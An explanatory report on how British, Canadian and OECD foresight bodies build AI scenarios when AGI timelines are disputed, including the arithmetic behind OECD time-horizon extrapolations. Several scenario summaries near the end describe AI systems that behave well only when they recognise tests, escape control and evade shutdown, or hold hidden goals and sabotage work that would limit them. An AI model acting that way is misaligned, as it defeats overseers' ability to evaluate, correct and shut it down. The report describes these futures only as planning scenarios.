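# How foresight bodies use scenarios when the dates for advanced AI are disputed

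## What scenario exercises are and which public bodies run them on AI

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several structured accounts, or scenarios, of how things could turn out, and check how a policy would fare in each. Since 2023, units in the British and Canadian governments have applied the method to artificial intelligence, as have units at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries.

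Public bodies run scenario exercises on AI because governments must decide now about schools, power grids, defence and labour law, and these decisions take years to have an effect. Developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, disagree with many outside researchers about when AI will match human abilities, and some researchers doubt that it ever will. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 40 experts describe an evidence dilemma in which policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time it exists it may be too late to make them.

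Scenarios are written by foresight bodies, which are public units, or organisations working with one, that study possible futures for policymakers. A typical example is Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, whose mandate, according to its *Foresight 2019* (2019), is to scan for emerging trends to help the government deal with new challenges and use new opportunities. Since 2015 it has been part of the Strategy Group under the Prime Minister's Office, where its findings can reach the officials who plan for the whole of government. Foresight bodies advise on policy but do not decide it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the office of Britain's chief scientific adviser, opens with the line "This is not a statement of policy."

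In August 2023, early in the OECD's work on AI futures, its staff began asking a group of outside experts to score 131 possible risks, benefits and policy solutions from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for how much like-minded governments could do about them. From the fifth of the items rated most important, the staff kept those that also scored in the upper half for what governments could do, and sorted them into desirable and undesirable futures for use in scenarios. When the group met that September, experts objected that the survey had covered the impact of AI at length but said much less about its speed, although the same change is far easier to absorb over twenty years than over three. The OECD team replied that it would work on forecasting time horizons later.

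### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, precisely enough to be scored afterwards. "There is a 70 per cent chance that an AI system will pass this exam by June 2027" is a forecast. A scenario describes one possible future that planners use to test their plans, whether or not they expect it to happen. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, the record of a workshop for Canadian officials, Cass-Beggs and da Mota invite readers to ask "What if they occurred?" of all the scenarios, and to set aside for a while which is most likely.

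The Government Office for Science distinguishes possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. Suppose a couple plan an outdoor wedding in England in June. Snow is possible because it would break no physical law. A thunderstorm is plausible because anyone can explain how one would come about. A dry afternoon with some cloud is probable, and unbroken sunshine is what the couple would prefer. A forecaster would tell them that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, while a scenario planner would have them imagine the day in a downpour and work out where the guests would stand, whether the band could still play and how late they could hire a tent. If the tent is cheap and also gives shade, they may well hire it without knowing the odds of rain, but they will want the odds if it would take up half their budget.

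Walking a plan through each scenario in this way is a stress test, one of three uses of scenarios that the Government Office for Science recommends to departments. Another is backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. The third is to see how a sudden shock would disrupt a policy, for instance if safety checks that everyone expected to work failed.

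Foresight bodies describe the arrival of human-level AI as deeply uncertain because there is no record to consult, such as the century of weather data available to a couple planning a June wedding. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science goes further and holds that more data and calculation cannot resolve such uncertainty, which is a stronger claim than the definition requires. Experts who disagree can still each give a probability, and much of the argument over AI scenarios is about whether those estimates are worth having.

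### From nuclear war to national planning

Herman Kahn made scenarios a policy tool in the 1950s, when he was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. His scenarios were imagined sequences of events through which a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Nobody had data on such wars, but Kahn wanted officials to think them through anyway.

Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, shortly before the 1973 oil crisis, his team presented Shell's managers with a scenario in which oil-producing countries held back supply and the price rose sharply. Wack cared more about changing how managers saw their situation than about being right. He called this "the gentle art of reperceiving", a phrase that a Singaporean official quotes with approval in the foreword to *Foresight 2017* (2017).

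Singapore's government adopted its scenario method from Shell. In the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future*, a former deputy secretary at the Ministry of Defence recalls writing a paper in the 1980s that proposed using Shell's method for policy work. The ministry adopted it first, and the rest of the government followed. According to *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning*, the Prime Minister's Office set up a Scenario Planning Office in 1995 and renamed it the Strategic Policy Office in 2003 to mark closer ties between foresight and strategy. The first national scenarios appeared in 1997. Five more sets followed over the next twenty years, and thousands of public servants were trained in the method.

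Foresight units working on AI today are closer to Kahn's position than to Wack's. Wack and the other planners at Shell knew the oil market, its main actors and its price history. Officials writing about AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything have no precedent to draw on.

### What would have to arrive, and when

The dispute over dates is partly about definitions, so two people who agree on every technical matter can still name different years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks, and the Government Office for Science defines it in nearly those terms. RAND (2025), in a study with the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, narrows the test to most "economically useful cognitive work". *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD's scenario paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues,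 2026), gives a stricter definition, in which AGI is at least as capable as humans on each of nine indicators, two of which concern physical manipulation and robotics. A system that could do all office work but could not mend a boiler would therefore be AGI under the British government's definition but not under the OECD paper's.

Superintelligence is a further stage, which Hobbs and colleagues define as AI that exceeds the most capable humans across most or all tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota define it more strictly, as AI that vastly exceeds human proficiency and might eventually be more capable than all humans combined.

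In this field, a timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Serious estimates for AGI range from a few years to past the middle of the century. Cass-Beggs and da Mota allow that it could be one or two years away. RAND considers it plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Some experts consulted by Hobbs and colleagues doubted that AI would reach human capabilities even within decades.

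### The exercises on AI

The first of these exercises was British. Officials and more than 70 experts built the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* during 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to public attention, but the office did not publish them until April 2025. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives for a day in Ottawa. The OECD paper followed in February 2026, as did *Foresight on AI* by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation. By June 2026 the British office had judged that AI, its funding and the surrounding geopolitics had changed enough to warrant new scenarios.

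| Exercise | Date | Horizon year | Scenarios | Odds given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | Built 2023, published April 2025 | 2030 | 5 | No |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for CIGI and the Privy Council Office | Workshop March 2025, report 2026 | 2030 | 5 | No |
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | February 2026 | 2030 | 4, each with two variants | No |
| Policy Horizons Canada | February 2026 | About 2035, going by its invented documents | 4 | No |
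| Government Office for Science, second set | June 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 5 | No |

Four of the five exercises use 2030 as their horizon year, and fixing the year lets them avoid the dispute over dates. They vary how capable AI is by then, from a slowdown or outright halt in progress to AI that surpasses human experts, whereas a timeline forecast picks a level of capability and estimates when it will arrive. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that they could have used the same trajectories for 2027 or 2035, and only the relative likelihood of each would have changed. An official who expects AGI in 2028 and a colleague who expects it in 2060 can therefore work from the same set of scenarios.

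Scenarios that end in 2030 may not distinguish a world in which AGI comes in 2045 from one in which it never comes, yet the two call for different pension systems, school curricula and treaties. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect fairly slow progress to 2030 and human-level systems in later decades. The British outlook reduces this problem by extending to 2040, although it warns that outcomes become much less certain over that span.

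Policy Horizons Canada's four scenarios differ mainly in how AI enters daily life, for example as a trusted companion or as an unreliable decision-maker that nobody can hold to account. They differ much less in how capable the best systems are by a given year.

None of the five teams gave a scenario a numerical probability, but they still made some judgements of likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a halt in AI progress unlikely and include it to mark the edge of the range. The word "plausible" also implies a judgement of likelihood throughout, since a planner who leaves out a future as implausible has in effect given it a probability close to zero.

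The five exercises drew on overlapping groups of people. Cass-Beggs led strategic foresight at the OECD before he moved to CIGI, and staff of Policy Horizons Canada ran two of the discussion groups at his workshop. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, a co-chair of the OECD's expert group, were among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the second British set. One of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper came from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that helped to write the 2026 scenarios. This overlap is normal in a small field and probably improves the drafting, but it makes agreement among these bodies on which futures are plausible weaker evidence than agreement among five separate teams would be.

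Two larger international efforts exist alongside the scenario sets. The first is a series of evidence reviews commissioned by governments that met at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), has more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel of nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The OECD says its scenarios fed into that review. The second is the UN panel that the General Assembly created in 2025, which released its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026 and is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

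The United Nations panel's summary of the pace of AI capability rests on a trend in time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. One study found that this length had been doubling every four to seven months for certain software tasks. The panel reasons that if this continues, AI agents will soon complete work that takes human programmers days or weeks, but it leaves open whether the trend will hold. Outside government, the Centre for Future Generations arranged its five scenarios of July 2025 by the speed of AI progress and by how few actors control the most advanced systems.

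Planners and their critics hold four views on how policy should account for the disputed dates. The OECD team would have governments prepare for every plausible capability level without assigning probabilities, because the evidence cannot yet rule any of them out. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would give priority to the early arrival of dangerous systems, because governments are least ready for it and it could do the most damage. Others would ignore the arrival date and plan for AI's effects on jobs, public services and security, since governments will have to respond to those effects with or without AGI. Forecasters would assign probabilities and check them against what happens, because they think no treasury can divide a budget among several futures without some idea of how likely each one is.

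## The case for a range without probabilities: the OECD's four paths to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues make the fullest case for planning across a range of futures without assigning them probabilities. Their OECD paper describes four paths that AI could take by 2030. Progress could stall at about the 2025 level, slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. They argue that the evidence is too weak to discount any of these paths or to forecast accurately which one AI will take.

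The team built the paths from published research, interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics, extrapolations of past trends, and standard foresight methods such as horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change). The OECD's expert group on AI futures then reviewed the drafts. The paths use evidence on AI capabilities up to October 2025.

### Why the evidence leaves the range open

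Most of the progress in generative AI between 2012 and 2023 came from building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power (compute). Researchers call the link between these inputs and performance "scaling laws", but Hobbs and colleagues stress that these are trends in past data and could weaken. The compute behind the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that this growth could last until 2030, which would allow a training run with 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a run might draw about 6 gigawatts of power, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all data centres in the United States were drawing at the time.

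Researchers also dispute how much the extra compute would improve AI's abilities, and both sides could cite GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It correctly answered 99.6% of a set of competition mathematics questions, compared with 42% for the earlier GPT-4o. Yet people who compared answers on a public ranking site did not prefer it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that many users never ask hard mathematical questions, and that some disliked its reserved tone. They add that OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used, so GPT-5 is poor evidence for either side.

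Developers have also begun to reward models for step-by-step reasoning that leads to correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Rapid progress could continue or accelerate if the skill carries over to problems without a clear answer; otherwise, AI could become excellent at a few subjects and remain mediocre elsewhere.

The fast path depends partly on AI helping to build better AI, but the trials available in 2025 gave conflicting results on whether AI speeds up programming. In field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own area of expertise were about 20% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up.

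Each path also has a historical analogue. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, at roughly 500 knots. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell at an accelerating rate after 2000. These cases show that technologies can follow all four shapes, but they don't help predict which one AI will follow, because the team chose each case to match a path it had already drawn.

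Hobbs and colleagues attribute the paths to politics and money as well as technology. Progress could stall because investment collapses or governments restrict development, and it could accelerate because governments support it. The probability of each path depends partly on what the paper's readers decide to do, which is a further reason for withholding odds, though Hobbs and colleagues do not spell this out.

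A sceptic could still object that Hobbs and colleagues never state how likely a path must be to count as plausible. A government would prepare differently for a one-in-fifty chance than for an even chance. Suppose an energy ministry is deciding how to power new data centres. Reserving sites and speeding up permits would cost little and help on most of the paths. But power stations built ahead of demand could sit idle if AI progress stalled and investors withdrew, so the ministry would want to know how likely a stall is before building them.

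### Nine indicators, scored from 1 to 5

Hobbs and colleagues describe how capable AI would be on each path using nine indicators that the OECD published in mid-2025. Each rates AI from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Two of the less obvious indicators are metacognition, a system's ability to check its own reasoning and recognize the limits of its knowledge, and robotic intelligence, the ability to act independently in a natural environment, among people and under uncertainty.

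| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
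| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Officials can use these scores to see which policies depend on how fast AI advances. AI reaches level 4 or better in language in every path except the one where progress stalls, so whether progress slows or continues matters little to a translation service. It matters far more to a ministry that hopes to put robots in care homes, because physical skills stay at level 2 if progress stalls or slows, reach level 3 if it continues, and fall short of human level even if it accelerates.

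The scores are judgements, and Hobbs and colleagues call them hypothetical. No formula connects them to the trend extrapolations, which use different categories of task. The scores are in whole points, so they don't show smaller changes, such as the improvements in creativity, memory and vision on the slow path. The main paths assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates.

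The OECD published the scale in trial form and asked AI researchers and policymakers for comments before releasing a full version. Each level describes what systems can do "accurately and consistently", so a system that succeeds at a task half the time would not qualify. The extrapolated task lengths, however, are based on a 50% success rate.

### Where AGI and superintelligence appear

Each path has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly. On the continuing path, for instance, AI could become creative and self-critical but remain unable to learn on the job, or it could master digital work while robots made no progress. According to the OECD's summary of a June 2024 meeting, one member of its expert group asked for similar scenarios, or "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically but familiar faults such as invented facts persist.

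Hobbs and colleagues include AGI and superintelligence only as variants of the fast path and label both "speculative". The fast path scores 5 on seven of the nine indicators and 4 on the other two, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. AGI, as they define it, would score 5 on all nine. Superintelligence would score 5 on those two indicators and above 5 on the other seven.

The label therefore makes AGI look more remote than it is in the paper's own scheme. The British government defines AGI in terms of cognitive tasks, and the fast path already meets that definition. Hobbs and colleagues present that path as one of four plausible outcomes for 2030. An official who skimmed the headings would probably miss this. The paper's closing assessment also counts the variants, including superintelligence, as plausible.

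At the expert group's June 2024 meeting, several members wanted to examine what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others thought AGI already received too much attention, or doubted that the concept was coherent. This disagreement may explain why AGI ended up in a variant, although Hobbs and colleagues do not give that reason.

### How the extrapolation works

An annex quantifies the paths using time horizons, a measure from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks, ranging from picking the right file out of a list to a full day of speeding up code. They timed skilled people on the tasks and tested AI models on the same ones. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon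 is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its chance of success is 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

A system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

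Hobbs and colleagues start their software extrapolation from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and apply a different rule on each path:

- If progress stalls, the horizon stops at twice the baseline, or 274 minutes.
- If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- If progress continues, the horizon doubles every seven months.
- If progress accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before.

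On the fast path the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 6.3 and the third 5.67. The time T that n doublings take is the sum of these shrinking intervals:

T = 7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)² + … + 7(0.9)ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original removes every term except the first and the last:

T − 0.9T = 7 − 7(0.9)ⁿ

T = 7(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 70(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

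Ten doublings therefore take about 46 months, and twenty take about 61. 0.9ⁿ stays above zero for any n, so T can never exceed 70 months. If we count from August 2025, when METR measured GPT-5, the formula gives tasks of unlimited length by June 2031.

Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an unlimited horizon, meaning that the length of a task would no longer limit its success. The speed of the predicted growth is harder to believe, because by the fiftieth doubling each one would take about a day, and developers could hardly build and train better systems at that rate. The formula can describe acceleration over a few years, but it must fail before the 70 months are up.

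On the slow path, the same steps give T = 7(1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3, which grows without limit as n increases. The fifth doubling takes 20 months. The table applies each rule for 56 months, from August 2025 to the spring of 2030, close to the paper's target of mid-2030.

| Path | Doublings in 56 months | Length of software task at 50% success | Figure in the OECD paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1, then none | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
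| Slows | 4.7 | about 58 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 8 | about 585 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | about 90,000 hours | more than 1 month |

AI performance soon exceeded the stall path's limit. In December 2025, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes on the same scale for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although with a wide margin of error.

The seven-month doubling time matters as much as the choice of path. Kwa and colleagues found signs that the pace had quickened in 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the doubling time since then at about four months. At that rate the horizon would double 14 times in 56 months, nearly as often as on the fast path, without any further acceleration. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven models, so using the longer record was defensible. Even so, "progress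 continues" could describe two very different futures, depending on whether the longer trend or the faster recent one holds.

Hobbs and colleagues repeat the exercise for six other kinds of task, using data METR gathered from existing tests. The baselines run from 1.8 minutes for operating a computer by sight to 741 minutes for answering advanced science questions. The doubling times run from 2.5 months for the science questions to 20 months for self-driving cars. METR warns that these results are noisy. It also found that the best models did hardly worse on the longer science questions than on the shorter ones, so a time horizon is a poor measure of their ability there. The software trend deserves more weight than the other six because it has the best data.

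### How the fast path's dates move

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and test other values. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the fast path's outcome would arrive in 2027. It would arrive in 2034 with a 3% speed-up and in 2037 with none. They caution that limits on energy and other inputs could slow progress after 2030, which makes the two later dates less certain.

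They do not state how many doublings the outcome requires, but their dates imply about 20. At a constant seven months per doubling, 20 doublings from August 2025 lead to 2037, and the same number reproduces their dates for the other speed-ups. The table compares this threshold with a much lower one, a horizon of one month, which takes 8.3 doublings to reach and is where Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating.

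| Speed-up per doubling | Longest possible time | Time to one month (8.3 doublings) | Time to 20 doublings | Date in the OECD paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 months | 22 months, mid-2027 | 23 months, mid-2027 | 2027 |
| 10% | 70 months | 41 months, early 2029 | 61 months, autumn 2030 | 2030 |
| 3% | 233 months | 52 months, late 2029 | 106 months, mid-2034 | 2034 |
| None | No limit | 58 months, mid-2030 | 140 months, spring 2037 | 2037 |

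The spread of dates comes largely from the higher threshold. For tasks of one month, every assumption about the speed-up gives a date between 2027 and 2030. The dates spread over ten years for 20 doublings, which would take the horizon to about 2.4 million hours, or 1,200 years of work for one person. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the measure stops being useful beyond one month, yet their dates for the fast path depend on the curve beyond that point.

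This sensitivity supports Hobbs and colleagues' caution about forecasting. Nobody had good evidence in 2025 for choosing 10% over 3%, and the choice moves the date by about four years. Some speed-ups may still be more believable than others. A forecaster could judge how likely each one is and derive a range of dates with probabilities, whereas Hobbs and colleagues picked one value to illustrate the path.

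### Two details in the arithmetic

The main text of the annex gives GPT-5's software horizon as 217 minutes, while the table beside it gives the correct figure of 137. METR reports 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, and someone probably copied "2:17" as 217. The error did not affect the projections, since the stall path's 4 hours is about double 137 minutes and far below double 217. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later raised the GPT-5 estimate to 214 minutes after changing its tasks, but the closeness to 217 is a coincidence.

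The conversion from minutes to days has a larger effect. Eight doublings of 137 minutes give 35,072 minutes, or about 585 hours. Hobbs and colleagues divide by 24 hours and report "24 days", but the underlying measure is the time a person spends working. At eight hours a day, 585 hours is 73 working days, or about three and a half months of full-time work. A reader who took "24 days" to mean working days would imagine a task of 192 hours, about a third of the true length.

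The same conversion determines where the extrapolation stops. In the paper, a month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 hours, "since humans cannot work 24/7". With a 167-hour month, the continuing path reaches one-month tasks in early 2029, more than a year before the date for which Hobbs and colleagues describe AI that can do a month of professional work. The slow path's "2 days" are also 24-hour days, equal to more than seven working days.

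These corrections make the projected systems more capable than the paper's wording suggests, but the 50% success rate makes them less so, since few managers would hand a project to a system that fails half the time. Hobbs and colleagues note that horizons at 80% success are five to ten times shorter, which would cut the continuing path's 585 hours to between about 60 and 120, or one and a half to three weeks of full-time work. All these lengths are also far beyond what anyone can yet measure well, since METR regards its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

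### What the experts expected

Although the paper gives no odds, Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what level of performance they expected in 2030. Their expectations clustered around the two middle paths, slow and continuing progress. The experts still thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some included a halt in progress or superintelligence in that range.

This information about likelihood appears only in a late chapter. The executive summary reports that the experts agreed with the assessment that no path could be discounted, but leaves out which ones they expected. An official who reads only the summary may well treat the four paths as equally likely.

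Among the reasons against a stall, Hobbs and colleagues also write that some new advances in algorithms are likely by 2030, and that larger models would probably bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. Both judgements imply that a complete stall is less likely than a slowdown, though neither indicates by how much.

The cluster deserves only limited weight because the interviewees were few and had little confidence in their own predictions. The two middle paths are also far apart. By 2030 the continuing path's software horizon is ten times as long as the slow path's, and its scores are a point higher on seven of the nine indicators. A government that planned only for these two paths would still face most of the uncertainty about office work and software, and would have no plan for the fast path, which could require the largest changes in policy.

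Hobbs and colleagues could have reported the cluster in their summary without inventing percentages. In 2024 the OECD's foresight unit was preparing a separate trial in which experts and practised forecasters would estimate the probability of particular benefits and risks of AI, so the OECD was not opposed to numbers in principle.

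## Building scenarios from combined uncertainties: the UK Government Office for Science

The OECD's four paths differ mainly in how fast AI improves. But governments facing equally capable AI could need quite different policies depending on whether a single company controlled the best systems or anyone could download them. So when the Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, it used a method called general morphological analysis to combine capability with four other uncertainties.

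In morphological analysis, planners list the main factors they are unsure about, write down possible outcomes for each, and lay out every combination. They then discard any combination whose outcomes are incompatible. A couple planning a wedding might consider the month (June or January), the place (a garden or a hall) and the number of guests (few or many), which gives eight possible weddings. Ruling out a garden in January removes two of the eight, one small and one large.

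### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office used desk research and expert workshops to list 27 uncertainties, including the supply of computer chips, public feeling about AI and the level of global conflict. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. For each, it described two extremes that it still considered plausible for 2030.

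| Critical uncertainty | Low extreme | High extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; systems answer requests under human oversight | Early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | Large technology companies control the main systems | Start-ups and open-source developers compete, and many people run systems locally |
| Safety | Safety measures lag behind AI development | Safety measures keep pace with AI development |
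| Use | AI plays a limited part in daily life | AI is part of many daily routines |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The office admitted that allowing only two outcomes was unrealistic, but it needed a manageable number of scenarios before it could restore the detail.

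It then tested every outcome against every other to find those that clashed. Five uncertainties form 10 pairs, and the extremes of each pair combine in four ways, so there are 40 tests. That is more than the 32 combinations, but each test is much easier because it involves two outcomes instead of five. Each failed test rules out eight combinations, since the other three uncertainties can combine in 2³ ways.

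If experts decide that open access and high global cooperation cannot occur together, because governments can hardly agree on rules for systems that nobody controls, they rule out the eight of the 32 combinations that contain that pair, leaving 24. The table adds two more such judgements. Experts in the office's workshops gave these reasons, but only as tendencies, and the choice of pairs to rule out is an illustration.

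| Pair struck out | Reason | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access with high cooperation | Cooperation is difficult when access is uncontrolled | 8 | 24 |
| High capability with high cooperation | Very capable systems could start an arms race | 4 more | 20 |
| Low safety with high use | People and businesses distrust unsafe systems | 5 more | 15 |

Eight combinations also have both high capability and high cooperation, but four of those have open access and were already excluded. The three judgements leave 15 combinations, close to the 13 on the office's actual shortlist.

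Ruling out pairs of outcomes at the start is quick, but it can discard a future that another factor would make plausible. People avoid AI they know is unsafe, though they might adopt it widely if it hid its faults. In Take-Off, one of the office's 2026 scenarios, governments in an arms race rush to use a system that conceals its own goals. The scenario has the lowest possible score for security and 4 out of 5 for adoption, so a team that had ruled out low safety with high use could not have written it.

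The office seems to have been aware of the danger, since it removed only combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent". Its experts thought high capability went best with controlled access, and low capability with open access. Even so, one final scenario combined the highest capability with the most open access. The office made this believable by imagining that open-source developers had linked several narrow systems into powerful agents that needed less computing power.

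Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios that had passed the consistency test and helped to pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. The other eight dropped out for reasons that had little to do with their likelihood, so a scenario's absence from the final set does not mean it is improbable.

At the low end of the first set, AI disappoints its investors and many of its users. In a second scenario, powerful open-source agents cause accidents and attacks. In a third, narrow systems start to displace workers. In a fourth, criminals exploit a "Wild West" of moderately capable tools. In the last, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, shortly before 2030 a large company launches a system it calls AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises their tests.

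Some of the experts thought that last scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for, and the office kept it. The office listed superintelligence as a "wildcard", a radical outcome that it considered possible but not likely by 2030, rather than giving it its own scenario. It suggested that departments use this wildcard as a shock to test their plans.

### The five scenarios of 2026

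For its second set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science separated AI's effect on jobs from its level of use, because a firm can use AI everywhere without dismissing anyone. This made six critical uncertainties. The office scored each from 1 to 5, which allowed 15,625 combinations. It rewrote its earlier scenarios using new evidence, merged two of them, and added one with new themes, rather than starting again from all the combinations.

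Scores of 1 and 5 mark the limits of what the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so none of the five British scenarios resembles the OECD's scenario in which progress stalls. In the two low-capability scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and none of the five represents the view that AI will stop improving sooner.

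The scenarios follow three capability trajectories:

- If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and completes some jobs that would take an experienced person days, but it struggles with open-ended work and still needs occasional human help.
- If progress continues, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It completes projects that would take a person a month or longer, with people setting the general direction.
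- If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, learns continuously and pursues goals over any length of time. Automated AI research has set off rapid rounds of self-improvement.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
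| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the slowest trajectory. In Slow Burn, a fall in AI share prices in 2028 slows growth for a while, firms restrict what AI may do, and job losses are mostly limited to junior staff and a few sectors. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones. Businesses gain cheap tools, but so do criminals and hostile states, and some systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

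The middle trajectory also leads to two very different economies. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and most firms automate whatever they can. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit leaves Britain. AI is equally capable in both scenarios, so an employment ministry could know exactly when such systems would arrive and still not know which labour market to prepare for.

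Take-Off is the only scenario on the fastest trajectory. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks and compress decades of scientific discovery into years. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls the most advanced systems, and the public uses versions about six months behind. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and sabotages work that might limit its freedom. Officials dismiss the warning signs because they fear falling behind China. Economic growth returns to post-war boom rates, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

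### How the office handles disputed dates

The office says that estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of its 2026 report. It also warns that the five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the future could mix them or move from one to another. Their probabilities therefore need not add up to 100 per cent. Weighting the five equally would put the chance of Take-Off at 20 per cent, but the set contains one such scenario only because of how the office assembled it.

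Instead of dating AGI, the office describes technical conditions that would bring it before or after 2030. It could come significantly later if developers need a fundamentally new approach, for instance because the transformer, the design underlying today's leading models, has limits that more computing power cannot overcome. It could come sooner if developers can improve and scale up present techniques fast enough. The office gives three examples of how that might happen:

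- Models keep improving when they use more computing power while answering.
- Developers find good ways to reward models for work that a computer cannot easily check, such as designing an experiment.
- Skills that models learn on easily checked problems, such as mathematics, carry over to other work.

These conditions make the dispute easier to investigate. Two officials who disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 may find that their disagreement is about whether training in mathematics makes a model better at planning, which researchers can test. But the office does not say how much of the improvement would have to carry over, or by when. The general condition is also close to circular, since "fast enough" can only mean fast enough to produce AGI before 2030.

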